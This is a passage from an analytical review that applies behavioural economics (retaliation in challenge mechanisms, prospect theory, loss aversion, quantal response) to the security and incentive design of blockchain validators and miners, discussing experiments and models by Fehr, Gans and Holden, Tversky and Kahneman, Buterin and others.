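The last two rows of the payoff table suggest why. A buyer who refuses loses 15 points and the seller loses 745, so the buyer gives up about 0.02 points for each point the seller loses. A buyer doesn't have to be very vengeful to accept that. A seller who wants to punish a lying buyer has to give up much more for each point of damage. If the buyer is sure to refuse, a seller who challenges a report of 240 loses 425 points and the buyer loses 335, so the seller gives up about 1.27 points for each point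 the buyer loses.

The mechanism could fail even if the sellers were neither vengeful nor confused. Under the payoffs in the table, a seller profits from challenging a report of 240 only if the buyer accepts at least 57 percent of the time. Most sellers who faced a small lie correctly expected the buyer to refuse, and most buyers correctly expected small lies to go unchallenged. A retaliating minority, or even the expectation of one, can therefore change what profit-seekers do.

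Fehr and colleagues concluded that error alone could not explain a refusal rate of 94 percent, because in the usual models of random error people choose the better-paying option at least half the time. The students had answered a questionnaire about revenge two weeks earlier. Buyers who scored above average on it were 28.5 percentage points more likely to tell a small lie after high effort, as one would expect if they knew they would refuse a challenge.

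Errors may still explain some of the refusals. In another version, students received fuller instructions and practised for six rounds against a computer that played to maximise its earnings. Fehr and colleagues write that this training did not reduce retaliation. But by their counts, buyers who had told small lies after high effort now refused only 23 of 42 challenges, or 55 percent. Either some of the original refusals came from misunderstanding, or practising against the computer made students see a challenge as less hostile. Buyers who had told the smallest possible lie still refused 15 of 20 challenges.

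Lowering the fine to 80, with slightly lower prices, brought a different problem. Sellers challenged every small lie after high effort, but 41 percent of buyers now announced the lowest value allowed, 100, even though they were almost sure to be caught. After paying the fine and buying the good at 105, these buyers were certain of 75 points. A truthful buyer would get 90 if the seller didn't challenge the report, but lose 80 if falsely accused of lying. Buyers who had turned down a fair gamble in a separate task were especially likely to choose this lie. They seem to have lied to avoid the risk that a seller would punish them for telling the truth.

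### Using the seller's anger

Fehr and colleagues then redesigned the mechanism so that a lie would anger the seller just before the seller decided whether to challenge it. Buyer and seller now announced the value at the same time. If they disagreed, the seller immediately paid a fine and then chose whether to challenge. A seller who had just lost money because of the buyer's lie had a reason to want revenge. Challenging was also less risky, because the seller no longer paid another fine if the buyer refused. With the original prices and fines, punishing a buyer who reported 240 would cost the seller about 0.52 points for each point of damage, down from 1.27.

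The appendix gives results for both mechanisms with and without the extra training:

| Mechanism and training | Sellers choosing high effort | Buyers telling the truth after high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Original, standard instructions | 57% | 38% |
| Original, extra training | 78% | 66% |
| Redesigned, standard instructions | 70% | 75% |
| Redesigned, extra training | 92% | 94% |

The redesign clearly helped, and it worked best among people who had practised. With standard instructions, sellers made 50 of the 53 challenges they could make against buyers who had understated the value, and buyers refused only 13 of them, compared with 64 of 79 in the original version. But sellers also made 69 challenges against buyers who had not understated the value. With training, they made only 13 such challenges.

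It also has a theoretical weakness. Fehr and colleagues prove that for some combinations of vengeful players, the new rules have an equilibrium in which both players announce the same false value. The original rules, with only one announcement, have no such equilibrium for the same players.

### Challenges and fines on a blockchain

Many blockchain designs also require deposits and fine people for lying, but most do not let the accused hurt the accuser. Software can detect on its own the violations that lead to slashing, as Gans and Gandal explain, so the accused validator has no offer to refuse. Optimistic rollups, which process payments outside a main chain and post the results there, let anyone challenge a result within a set period. A challenger may have to put down a deposit too, but the main chain can check the disputed calculation and take the deposit of whoever was wrong. In the Melbourne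 experiment, only the buyer and seller could check the value of the good.

Blockchains face a similar problem in establishing whether a block proposer left out a payment that users had sent. Other validators may have seen the payment, but the chain holds no record of it. Gans and Holden (2022), in *Mechanism Design Approaches to Blockchain Consensus*, propose using subgame-perfect implementation here, and Gans (2023), in *Rules Versus Mechanisms*, develops the case for such mechanisms. The 2022 paper contains proofs but no experiments.

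In their proposal, the software picks two validators at random, a proposer and a confirmer, and each submits a block without seeing the other's. If the blocks match, the software adds the block to the chain and the proposer earns a reward *R*. If they differ, both pay a fine *F* and the proposer may submit a second block. If the second block matches the confirmer's, the proposer earns *R* and the confirmer gets the fine back. Otherwise neither gets the fine back, and the software starts again with two other validators.

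Suppose the reward is 10, the fine is 1, and the proposer is an attacker who would gain 50 from a false block. An honest confirmer submits the true block, so the two submissions differ. The attacker can then switch to the true block and end up with 9, or persist and lose 1. Switching is better, but submitting the true block from the start would have earned 10. Gans and Holden prove that, for any positive fine, both validators submit the true block in the only subgame-perfect outcome.

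Retaliation works differently here than in Melbourne. An attacker who persists out of spite gives up a reward of 10 to destroy the confirmer's refund of 1. The confirmer also can't give in as the sellers did, because they don't know what the false block contains. To intimidate confirmers, an attacker would have to publish the false block in advance and threaten to persist against anyone who contradicted it. A confirmer who believed the threat would lose 1 by telling the truth and nothing by copying the false block. Gans and Holden recognise that their result depends on nobody else knowing which false block an attacker wants.

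A spiteful confirmer can do much more damage for each dollar lost. By submitting nonsense, the confirmer loses 1 and turns an honest proposer's gain of 10 into a loss of 1, so each dollar of damage costs the confirmer about 9 cents. Gans and Holden concede that fining a proposer who told the truth seems harsh, but argue that no confirmer has a reason to cause this. The Melbourne buyers would have had a reason if they were angry enough, and a rival company might have one too.

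### How large the fine has to be

A small fine also gives little protection if one attacker controls many validators, because the software may pick two of them. Let *s* be the attacker's share of all validators and *θ* the gain from a false block. Gans and Holden calculate that attacking pays if

*s* > (*R* + *F*)/(*R* + *θ* + *F*).

With the numbers above, that is about 18 percent. But the formula assumes that an attacker who meets an honest confirmer loses the reward as well as the fine. In their own proof, that attacker switches to the true block and still collects the reward. A failed attempt then costs only *F*, and attacking pays if

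*s* > *F*/(*θ* + *F*),

which is about 2 percent. To deter an attacker with a third of the validators, the fine would have to rise from 1 to 25.

At 25, the spiteful confirmer has to pay 25 to cause 35 units of damage, so that form of spite is much less attractive. But a spiteful proposer can now destroy a refund of 25 by giving up a reward of 10. Raising the fine to stop coalitions therefore makes revenge cheaper for a caught attacker, though it would still cost 40 cents for each dollar destroyed, about 20 times the price in Melbourne.

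A more ordinary danger is that validators honestly disagree. The proof assumes that every validator knows the true block and knows that the others know it, but on a real network messages arrive late and in different orders. Gans and Holden expect the result to survive some imperfections, citing theoretical work on similar mechanisms. An earlier experiment that Holden helped to run gives less reason for confidence. In *Subgame Perfect Implementation under Perfect and Almost Perfect Information*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2014) found that many people lied under a mechanism of Moore and Repullo's type even when everyone knew the good's value, and that a little uncertainty about the value made lying more common. They attributed the failures to people's doubts about whether their partners would act rationally.

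Gans and Holden's other proposal is for chains that have split into two branches. The software compares the branches and picks a validator from each. If a payment appears on only one branch, the validator from the other branch must say whether the payment is invalid. If that validator disputes it, both validators pay a fine, and the one whose branch contains the payment decides whether it stays. If it stays, both fines are destroyed. If it is dropped, the validator who disputed it gets their fine back. Someone trying to erase a payment therefore expects to lose money.

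Anger would help in this case. The deciding validator is fined either way, so one who cares only about money has no reason to prefer either answer. Gans and Holden resolve this by assuming that honest validators value the true chain. A wish to punish the person who caused the fine would favour the same answer, much as the redesigned experiment put the seller's anger to use. Neither motive helps if the attacker controls both validators, which would happen about 9 percent of the time for an attacker with 30 percent of the validators on each branch.

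### From students to validators

The Melbourne students retaliated even though they were anonymous to one another and changed partners every round, so anonymity alone is unlikely to stop validators from retaliating. But the experimenters made sure that the buyer and the seller were different people, which a permissionless system cannot do.

Validators also leave most decisions to software. An operator who wanted revenge would have to change the program or step in by hand, and few people would bother over a small loss. But deciding in advance does not always make people more forgiving. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders in the ultimatum game were less willing to accept an offer when they had to state beforehand which offers they would take. If somebody distributed software that retaliated automatically, operators would need to be angry only when they installed it.

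Large operators deal with each other repeatedly, which gives even a pure profit-seeker a motive to retaliate. Refusing a challenge today may be worth the loss if it discourages challenges for the next year. The experiments deliberately excluded this motive, so they probably understate how often established companies would punish an accuser. However, professional operators also decide in groups, know their systems well and may have far more money at stake than the students did, which suggests they would retaliate less often. Nobody in these experiments was running a validator, so the results can't be used to estimate numerically how often validators would retaliate.

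### When the threat of revenge protects people

Proposers in the ultimatum game offer 40 percent on average. In the dictator game, the other player cannot refuse, and Christoph Engel's *Dictator Games* (2011), a review of more than a hundred studies, found that people give away about 28 percent on average. Much of the difference probably comes from responders' willingness to lose money to punish a low offer. The threat of rejection is credible because responders might be angry enough to carry it out, which they would not do if they wanted only money.

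The same could be true of a theft from an exchange. Say a thief can take $10 million by rewriting a chain, and the victim could reverse the theft with a counterattack costing $12 million. A victim who cares only about money would let the thief keep it. But if the thief believes the victim would pay the extra $2 million for the satisfaction of winning, the theft is no longer worth attempting. In the model by Moroz and colleagues, victims counterattack for the money. A taste for revenge would make the threat stronger.

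Attackers can want revenge too, and it may look cheap. By one estimate, a majority of Bitcoin's mining power would cost about $29 billion. A saboteur who used it to make every bitcoin worthless would destroy roughly $1.5 trillion, spending about 2 cents for each dollar destroyed. The Melbourne buyers took revenge at the same rate, but each gave up only 15 points, and the Indian villagers almost stopped rejecting low offers when a rejection would have cost them weeks of wages.

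## Experiments on risk and loss, and whom they describe

A responder who rejects an offer in the ultimatum game knows exactly what the rejection will cost. Someone who attacks a blockchain usually doesn't, because the attack may fail and nobody can be sure how far the coin's price will fall. Most incentive models deal with this uncertainty by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding up the results. Psychologists have shown for nearly half a century that people do not choose between gambles this way.

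### A pair of choices that no payoff table fits

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, asked 95 people to choose between a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 percent chance of 4,000. Eighty percent took the certain sum. The same people also chose between a 25 percent chance of 3,000 and a 20 percent chance of 4,000, and 65 percent chose the 4,000. So at least 45 percent must have taken the certain 3,000 in the first choice and the chance of 4,000 in the second.

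The second question is the first with every probability divided by four. If *u* is the utility of each prize, with zero for winning nothing, then taking the certain 3,000 means *u*(3,000) is greater than 0.8*u*(4,000). Preferring the 20 percent chance means 0.2*u*(4,000) is greater than 0.25*u*(3,000). Multiplying this second inequality by four gives the opposite of the first, so no values of *u* satisfy both.

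Hodgson's example of someone who prefers a certain $10 to a 2 percent chance of $1,000 poses no such problem, since a dislike of risk explains it. To make the theory fit the choices involving a sure 3,000, an analyst would have to change the outcomes, for instance by adding the regret of turning down the 3,000 and ending up with nothing.

### What gains and losses feel like

Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, prospect theory, changes the averaging in two ways. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, not by the total wealth they end up with, and they give each outcome a weight that differs from its probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on both. They had 25 graduate students compare gambles with sure sums over three one-hour sessions, then fitted formulas to each student's choices. With the median results, the felt value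 of an amount *x* is

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for a gain, and −2.25(−*x*)^0.88 for a loss.

The weight of an outcome with probability *p* is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^*γ* / (*p*^*γ* + (1 − *p*)^*γ*)^(1/*γ*),

where *γ* is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

A gain of $100 then has a felt value of 57.5, and a loss of $100 has a felt value of −129.5. The formula gives a 5 percent chance of losing $100 a weight of 0.111, more than twice the real probability, and a felt value of −14.4. A certain loss of about $8 would feel equally bad, although the gamble loses only $5 on average. The students' median answer for this gamble was $8.

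Suppose a validator could break a rule with an even chance of gaining $150 or losing $100 of its deposit. On average it would gain $25, so a validator that maximised expected money would break the rule. The median student wanted a possible gain of $202 before accepting an even chance of losing $100. If validators are like these students, deposits deter them more than the usual calculation suggests.

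The same formulas predict that people will gamble recklessly when they expect to lose anyway. By Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a certain loss of $100 feels as bad as a 64 percent chance of losing $200, which costs $128 on average. Hallam-Baker's mining consortium would be taking this kind of gamble by rewriting the chain to avoid bankruptcy. But its owners may also have an ordinary financial reason to gamble, since a company's owners usually can't lose more than they put in.

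The formulas are least reliable for very rare events. Tversky and Kahneman found a good fit for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent, but warned that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. A careful validator's chance of being slashed in a given year is probably well below 5 percent, so these experiments can't show whether operators worry about it too much or too little.

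### How well the findings have lasted

Ruggeri et al. (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 of the 20 questions from the 1979 study to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They reproduced the results for 94 percent of the questions and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions. The comparison above, between a certain 3,000 and a chance of it, held in every country. Most effects were smaller than in 1979. In the second question of that pair, for example, only 51 percent chose the chance of 4,000.

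Ruggeri et al. report that prospect theory could account for 91 percent of the paired answers and expected utility for about 44 percent. This comparison favours prospect theory, which permits every pattern that expected utility permits and some others. The direction of departures from expected utility is a better test. About 47 percent of answers departed in the way prospect theory predicts and 9 percent in the opposite way, whereas carelessness alone would have produced many departures in both directions.

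The reflection effect, the switch from avoiding risk with gains to seeking it with losses, was the weakest result. It appeared in 73 percent of the tests across countries, while the other effects appeared everywhere. *How does decision-making change during challenging times?* found that the effect largely disappeared among Italians questioned during very uncertain periods, who preferred guaranteed outcomes. Both findings weaken the case that a failing mining company would gamble on an attack just because it was losing money.

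Those questions did not measure how much more losses weigh than gains. The usual figure of 2.25 comes from the 25 students. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) have since combined 607 estimates from 150 articles in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*. They found an average of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true mean is between 1.820 and 2.102. A 2021 version of the paper reports that 93.9 percent of the estimates were above 1, meaning that losses weighed more than gains, and that the median was 1.69. It also describes how Walasek and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from 17 articles and got an average of 1.31. With the rest of the formula unchanged, a $100 loss has a felt value of −112 at 1.955 and −75 at 1.31, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

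The other parameters vary too. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, collected 812 estimates from 166 papers covering 52,000 people. They found strong evidence that people respond too little to differences between middling probabilities. But the best predictor of a study's estimates was how the researchers asked the questions, and much of the variation remained unexplained. Anyone who uses these parameters to model validators should therefore try a wide range of values.

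### Taste or miscalculation

Someone who hates losses may have an unusual utility function, or may be bad at working out what a gamble is worth. The difference matters for a blockchain because a calculator or a better program could correct the bad arithmetic but wouldn't change the utility function.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this by removing the risk. Participants valued lotteries, such as a 10 percent chance of $25, and riskless versions, such as 10 percent of $25 for certain ($2.50). They made similar errors with both. They showed apparent loss aversion even when they could not lose anything. Oprea concluded that much of the evidence for prospect theory reflects mistakes people make with complicated problems.

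Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) objected in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment* that many participants had misunderstood the task. The similarity came from the 75 percent who got at least one comprehension question wrong. Oprea (2025) replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the original result still held among the other 25 percent when measured by average answers instead of the median. The dispute leaves open how much of prospect theory describes what people want. At the least, a confusing presentation seems able to produce similar behaviour, and slashing rules are harder to follow than a lottery.

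### Traders, bankers and fund managers

Students may be a poor guide to companies that run thousands of machines, but professionals can also choose inconsistently. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers hypothetical bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones share index. In the first question, 68 percent preferred a certain $25,000 to a bet that could pay $75,000 but might pay nothing. The second question took away $25,000 from both options in the case where the index rose by less than 30 points. Since both options lost the same amount in the same case, the change should not have affected anyone's choice, yet 77 percent now chose the bet. Among the managers, 53 percent made the inconsistent pair of choices, compared with 46 percent of 98 Stanford students who faced a similar pair about a football game, for much smaller sums.

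Haigh and List (2005), in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, found that traders from the Chicago Board of Trade showed more myopic loss aversion than students did, although they had expected that experience might weaken it. Myopic loss aversion is the tendency of people who dislike losses to take less risk when they check their results more often. For example, suppose a person weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains and is offered a coin flip that wins $200 or loses $100. One flip is worth 100 − 112.5, or −12.5, so the person declines. Two flips judged together could gain $400, gain $100 or lose $200, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. They are worth 100 + 50 − 112.5, or 37.5, so the person accepts.

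Other professionals were less sensitive to losses. In *Do financial professionals behave according to prospect theory?*, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Kammoun (2013) found that private bankers and fund managers showed the usual pattern of risk-taking but less loss aversion than laboratory studies commonly report. A substantial minority largely ignored losses. Such people would be harder to deter with a deposit than Tversky and Kahneman's students.

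In *Irrational beliefs may drive the disposition effect*, 34 percent of 237 finance professionals showed the disposition effect, a tendency to sell investments that have risen and keep those that have fallen. They seemed to do this mainly because they misjudged probabilities after receiving new information, not because they had unusual attitudes to risk. Professional experience evidently doesn't remove these errors, but the results differ too much between groups to predict how a mining company would behave. All of these people also made their own decisions, whereas miners and validators leave most of theirs to software.

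### People who choose programs

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, took up that difference before Ethereum launched. In *Software and Bounded Rationality*, Buterin (2014) argued that blockchain models treat each computer as a player, when it really combines a user with one or more software providers. Users rarely check the code. They choose programs based on things like ease of use and how often they have heard of them, and then mostly keep the default settings.

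Buterin says defaults create an artificial switching cost, so a user changes programs only if the gain is larger than this cost. His example is file-sharing on BitTorrent, which Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern also used to illustrate altruistic participants. Uploading files to strangers uses bandwidth, carries legal risk and pays nothing. But software providers want their programs to be useful, so they turn uploading on by default, and most users are too lazy to turn it off.

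The argument also applied to a weakness of early proof-of-stake designs. When a chain split, a validator could vote for both branches at no cost and be sure of backing the winner. If every profit-seeker did so, an attacker would need only more stake than the altruists. Buterin replied that ordinary users would vote twice only if somebody wrote and advertised a program for it. He was more worried about companies that hold other people's coins, because they have the skill to modify software and little of their own wealth at stake. Ethereum now slashes validators for conflicting votes, so it no longer relies on users' laziness to prevent double voting.

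Laziness is weak protection because one person can write a cheating program that everyone else can use. In an invented example, 10,000 validators could each gain $50 a year by cheating, but writing the necessary program costs $5,000. None of them would write it for their own use. If somebody publishes the program and installing it takes effort worth only $20, all 10,000 have a reason to cheat. The network's security would then have depended on the motives of one programmer, who might want to sabotage it.

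Shared software also makes mistakes happen together. Buterin points out that if thousands of computers failed independently, there would be almost no chance of even 5 percent failing at once. Yet Bitcoin had already suffered two outages. In 2010, someone exploited an arithmetic bug to create coins from nothing, and it took nine hours to fix the bug and reverse the chain. In March 2013, the chain split when a new version of the program accepted a block that old versions rejected.

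Buterin gives examples but no measurements. He calls designing protocols around human weaknesses "a dangerous game" because education and culture may change people's habits, and he considers the desire for money a more dependable motive. He advises looking for protocols that are safe when thousands of people decide separately but unsafe when a few software providers decide for them.

### A laboratory market with miners

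Lambrecht, Sofianos and Xu (2023), in *Does mining fuel bubbles?*, studied mining itself in the laboratory. They ran 36 small markets with 286 participants, mostly undergraduates, who traded an artificial asset over 15 two-minute periods. Everyone knew that each unit would pay 0, 15, 30 or 67 points at the end with equal probability, and so was worth 28 on average.

In some markets, participants received the asset as a gift. In others, they started with only cash and had to mine the asset. Mining cost 5.4 points a unit at first, and the cost rose by half each period if everyone mined as much as the rules allowed. The researchers also varied whether all the traders or only half could receive the gift or mine, which gave four treatments with nine markets in each.

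Prices in the gift markets stayed fairly close to 28. The median price peaked at more than 200 percent above that value when everyone could mine, and at almost 400 percent above it when only half could. In both mining treatments, more than 70 percent of traders bought at prices over 67, the most a unit could pay. A taste for risk can explain such a purchase only if the buyer hopes to resell. Participants kept mining after the cost rose above 28, which made sense for each of them while prices were high but wasted the group's money. The bubble came earlier when only half could mine, but its overall size did not differ significantly between the two mining treatments.

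Mining had both added a cost and slowed the asset's arrival on the market. In a second experiment, with 142 new participants, Lambrecht and colleagues gave the asset away on the same slow schedule. When everyone received it, the bubbles were about as large as with mining. When only half did, prices were between those in the matching gift and mining markets, and neither difference was statistically significant. Slow supply therefore seems to explain much of what the paper's title attributes to mining.

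The experiment tested only pricing. Participants had no chain to rewrite, no way to cheat and no way to bet on a fall in price, so its relevance to security is indirect. Under Budish's zero-profit condition, spending on mining follows the value of the block reward, so a bubble would attract more machines and make an attack more expensive, and a crash would do the reverse. The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that traders would respond to an attack in proportion to the damage, which matters because a thief's profit depends heavily on how far the price falls.

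### What loss aversion says about a saboteur

All these experiments concern how people value uncertain gains and losses of money, and most of the participants were students or finance professionals. The results show little about how much a government or a political movement would give up to destroy a currency. Prospect theory can adjust the weight of a gain or a loss, but an analyst first has to find out what the attacker counts as a gain.

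The state in the earlier example valued Bitcoin's collapse at $40 billion and would lose $10.3 billion of mining hardware. If it weighed that loss 1.955 times, the average found by Brown and colleagues, the hardware would count as about $20 billion and the state would still attack. Loss aversion would deter a state that valued the collapse at $15 billion and would otherwise attack. This adjustment assumes that officials feel the cost as a loss, which they may not if they are spending a budget that somebody else has already approved.

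## Simulations and formal models built on behavioural findings

Some researchers take a laboratory finding such as loss aversion, build it into a model of blockchain mining or validating, and calculate what would happen. They don't observe any miners or validators. Their results can show that an assumption about behaviour would matter if it were true, but the size of the effect depends on numbers taken from other settings or chosen by the researchers.

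### A block as an offer

The number of new coins Bitcoin pays miners for each block halves about every four years and will eventually reach zero, leaving miners with only the fees users attach to their transactions. *Agent-based Modelling of Bitcoin Consensus without Block Rewards* (Kraner, Li and colleagues, 2022) argues that each block will then resemble an offer in the ultimatum game. A miner who finds a block decides how many waiting transactions to include, and so how many fees to leave for others. Under Bitcoin's rules, the other miners should build on the longest branch however the fees are split, but in this model they may refuse a block if the miner who found it seems greedy.

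Each simulated miner has two fixed numbers between 0 and 1. The first, *p*, is the share of the waiting transactions that the miner takes after finding a block, up to a limit of 100 transactions. The second, *q*, is the largest share that the miner will let another miner take. If 200 transactions with equal fees are waiting, a miner with a *p* of 0.4 takes 80 of them. Another miner with a *q* of 0.5 accepts the block and builds on it, while a third with a *q* of 0.3 rejects it and keeps mining on the previous block.

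Once miners are on different branches, they compare all the transactions since the split. Say a miner's own branch has processed 40 transactions since then, another 160 are waiting, and a longer rival branch has processed 90. Switching would mean giving up 90 of a possible 200 transactions, or 45 percent, so the miner switches only if *q* is at least 0.45.

Kraner and colleagues simulated 100 miners over about 1,000 blocks, first giving every miner the same *p* and the same *q*. When transactions were plentiful, the miners agreed on one chain for almost any pair of values. The limit on block size explains this better than generosity does. When 10,000 transactions are waiting, a full block takes only 1 percent of them, which nearly any miner will accept.

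When transactions were scarce, agreement required a more favourable combination of *p* and *q*, partly because miners cannot split a transaction. If three are waiting, a miner with a *p* of 0.55 rounds 1.65 up to two and takes 67 percent. Miners with a *q* of 0.6 would accept a block that took 55 percent, but they reject this one.

The researchers then drew each miner's *p* and *q* at random, with all values equally likely. Unanimous agreement among the 100 miners disappeared, except on some blocks when transactions were extremely plentiful. Partial cooperation was more durable. When transactions arrived at 100 times the rate that blocks could process them, almost all blocks ended up on a single long branch, but this share fell steadily as transactions became scarcer. The paper concludes that a Bitcoin without block rewards will need a steady backlog of unprocessed transactions.

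If the size limit doesn't apply and both numbers are random, a miner rejects about half of all blocks, whereas people in real ultimatum games rejected 16 percent of offers in the results that Oosterbeek and colleagues combined. The test of agreement is also strict, since a block counts only if every miner accepts it. Among 100 random values of *q*, the lowest will be about 0.01 on average, and one miner with a value that low is enough to prevent agreement.

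The simulated miners' decisions also don't depend on what a refusal costs them. A miner left alone on a branch keeps refusing, even though no one else recognises the fees it collects there. In the Indian villages, people almost stopped rejecting low offers when a rejection became expensive. Insisting on fairness also earns a small miner very little, because the fees that a modest block leaves behind go to whoever finds the next blocks, and a miner with 1 percent of the power can expect only about 1 percent of them. Kraner and colleagues suggest that future models should let miners change their strategies in response to their earnings.

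The profit motive alone could produce similar refusals. Suppose a block takes 90 of 100 equal fees. A miner who builds on it can collect at most the remaining 10. The miner could instead make a competing block that takes 50 and leaves 50, which gives other miners a reason to prefer the new branch. Kraner and colleagues credit Carlsten and colleagues with showing that this undercutting threatens a chain that pays miners only in fees.

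Lee (2026), in *Bitcoin After Block Rewards*, also finds a danger without assuming any taste for fairness. Let *X* be everything a block pays and *G* the extra gain from breaking the rules, for example by holding a finished block back for *w* seconds. The delay makes it likelier that a rival block wins. With one block every 600 seconds on average, Lee's assumptions imply that breaking the rules pays if

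*G* ≥ (*e*^(*w*/600) − 1)*X*.

For a delay of six seconds, *G* has to be about 1 percent of *X*. That is 0.032 bitcoins if the block pays 3.2 bitcoins, but only 0.001 if it pays 0.1 in fees. Lee found no large or lasting deviation around the 2024 halving, and concludes that without block rewards a gain equal to a very small fraction of the fees could be enough. A fee-only Bitcoin could therefore be unstable even if every miner wanted only money, and we can't tell from the fairness simulation how much worse a sense of fairness would make the instability.

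### The money edge and the felt edge

*When Incentives Feel Different* (2025) applies prospect theory to Ethereum's validators. It distinguishes a "money edge", how much more a validator expects to earn by cooperating than by deviating, from a "felt edge", the same comparison with gains, losses and probabilities adjusted according to prospect theory. If the money edge is positive and the felt edge is negative, a validator expects to earn more by cooperating but still prefers to deviate.

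In the paper's example, a cooperating validator earns 0.8 units, pays costs of 0.3 and has a 5 percent chance of a penalty of 2.0, for an average gain of 0.4. Deviating loses 0.1 on average, so cooperating earns 0.5 more. The paper puts the felt value of cooperating at about −0.52 and treats this as a case where honest validation is profitable but feels unattractive.

Some of the arithmetic is wrong. The paper says that a 5 percent chance feels like about 17 percent, but Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula gives about 13 percent with their parameter for gains, which the paper uses, and 11 percent with their parameter for losses. The total of −0.52 also does not follow from the paper's own figures. The reward has a felt value of 0.82, the cost −0.78 and the penalty, at a weight of 17 percent, −0.70, which add up to −0.66. Using the correct weight of 11 percent makes the penalty −0.46 and the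 total −0.42.

The total is negative in every version, so these slips don't change the paper's conclusion. A more serious problem is that −0.52 is the felt value of cooperating, whereas the felt edge is the difference between the felt values of cooperating and deviating. By the paper's definitions, a validator who deviates gives up the reward and avoids the cost but faces the same 5 percent risk of losing 2.0, an average loss of 0.1. Because this risk is the same for both choices, it cancels out of the money edge, which is 0.8 minus 0.3, and out of the felt edge too. The felt edge is then 0.82 minus 0.78, a small advantage of about 0.04 for cooperating, whatever weight the 5 percent receives.

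The advantage is small because the calculation treats the reward as a gain and the cost as a separate loss, and losses count 2.25 times as heavily as gains. A validator might instead combine the two into a net gain of 0.5, which has a felt value of 0.54. The table shows both versions, and each treats the penalty as a separate loss with a weight of 11 percent.

| How the validator sees reward and cost | Felt value of cooperating | Felt value of deviating | Felt value of not being a validator |
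|---|---|---|---|
| As a gain and a separate loss | −0.42 | −0.46 | 0 |
| As one net gain | 0.08 | −0.46 | 0 |

Cooperating beats deviating in both rows, by 0.04 or by 0.54. The last column matters for the decision to become a validator. Somebody who never becomes one can't be penalised, so the fear of penalties may keep people from joining even if it gives existing validators no reason to misbehave. Whether it does so here depends entirely on whether people weigh costs and rewards separately or together. A person who pays the electricity bill in dollars and receives rewards in ether may well weigh them separately, while a company that looks at its monthly profit probably combines them. The paper has no evidence on which is more common.

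The reference point for gains and losses also matters. *Proof-of-Prospect-Theory* (2023), which uses the same kind of formulas to design a consensus mechanism, notes that people can value the same outcome differently depending on what they compare it with. The example in *When Incentives Feel Different* appears to measure everything from zero, but the paper's formal definitions measure rewards against what a cooperating validator normally earns after costs. In the example, that baseline is 0.5, so a deviator who receives no reward feels a loss of 0.5. If all losses count 2.25 times and gains count in full, the felt edge rises to about 0.79.

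The paper's warning can still prove correct when cooperation earns only slightly more than deviation. If the cost in the example were 0.6 instead of 0.3, cooperation would still earn 0.2 more, but its felt advantage under the formal definitions would be about −0.25.

### Borrowed numbers

These felt values all use parameters from the 25 graduate students in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment. When reward and cost feel separate, the felt edge over deviating is positive only if the reward is more than about 2.5 times the cost. The ratio in the example is 2.7, so a slightly higher cost would have reversed the result. The threshold falls to 2.1 with the average loss aversion of 1.955 that Brown and colleagues found, and to 1.4 with the figure of 1.31 from Walasek and colleagues' reanalysis. A designer using this calculation would need to know which loss-aversion figure applies to validators.

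*When Incentives Feel Different* acknowledges that its parameters do not come from validators. It proposes estimating them from records of validators' behaviour or from experiments in which validators and experienced Ethereum users choose between realistic gambles. The records might also show whether proposers treat their irregular income from ordering transactions like a lottery ticket, as the paper suggests. The model leaves out malicious participants, so good estimates would improve its predictions about ordinary operators but would not enable it to predict sabotage.

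Who pays the penalty also needs more attention. The paper builds on Chen and Golab's *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Validator Strategies in Ethereum 2.0* (2024), which examines whether a validator could gain by switching off its machine to save money. In their model the costs continue either way, and only a validator who goes offline pays a penalty. A validator who votes correctly on all three questions earns 54 parts of a standard reward. One who is offline earns nothing and loses only 40, because missing the third vote carries no penalty. Staying online is therefore better by 94 parts, and Chen and Golab prove that it is the best choice whatever the other validators do.

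Loss aversion strengthens that result because going offline causes the only loss that differs between the choices. *Reward Mechanism for Blockchains Using Evolutionary Game Theory* (2021) cites Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains as a reason to punish validators who depart from the honest majority. *When Incentives Feel Different* uses the same finding to suggest that Ethereum may need softer penalties or higher rewards.

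Both suggestions can be right about different penalties. If people hate losses, a fine that only cheats pay becomes a better deterrent, whereas the risk of being fined by accident makes honest work less attractive to careful people. Slashing on Ethereum has mostly punished mistakes, so the second effect deserves some weight, although we can't tell how much from these models.

### Miners who make random errors

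Prospect theory assumes that people depart from expected value in a particular direction, whereas a quantal response equilibrium allows errors in any direction. People choose options with higher payoffs more often, and each person accounts for the errors that others are likely to make. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option with payoff *u* is proportional to *e*^(*λu*). People choose at random when *λ* is zero and come closer to always choosing the best option as *λ* grows.

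An owner who never made mistakes would switch off an old mining machine that loses $1 a day. The formula predicts that 27 percent of owners would leave it on if *λ* is 1, and about 5 percent if *λ* is 3.

Nadendla and Varshney used this idea to model mining as an auction in which every bidder pays, because miners spend money on computing whether or not they find a block. According to *When Incentives Feel Different*, they found that such errors could lead to more participation than a Nash equilibrium predicts. In Budish's terms, the extra machines would make a majority attack more expensive, but the miners running them would lose money.

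Errors can also reduce mining. If the old machine earned $1 a day, then under the same formula 27 percent of owners would leave it switched off. The net effect depends on the size of *λ* and on the numbers of slightly profitable and slightly unprofitable machines. An estimate of *λ* from students in a laboratory might not apply well to companies that use software to decide when to mine.

### Validators who copy success

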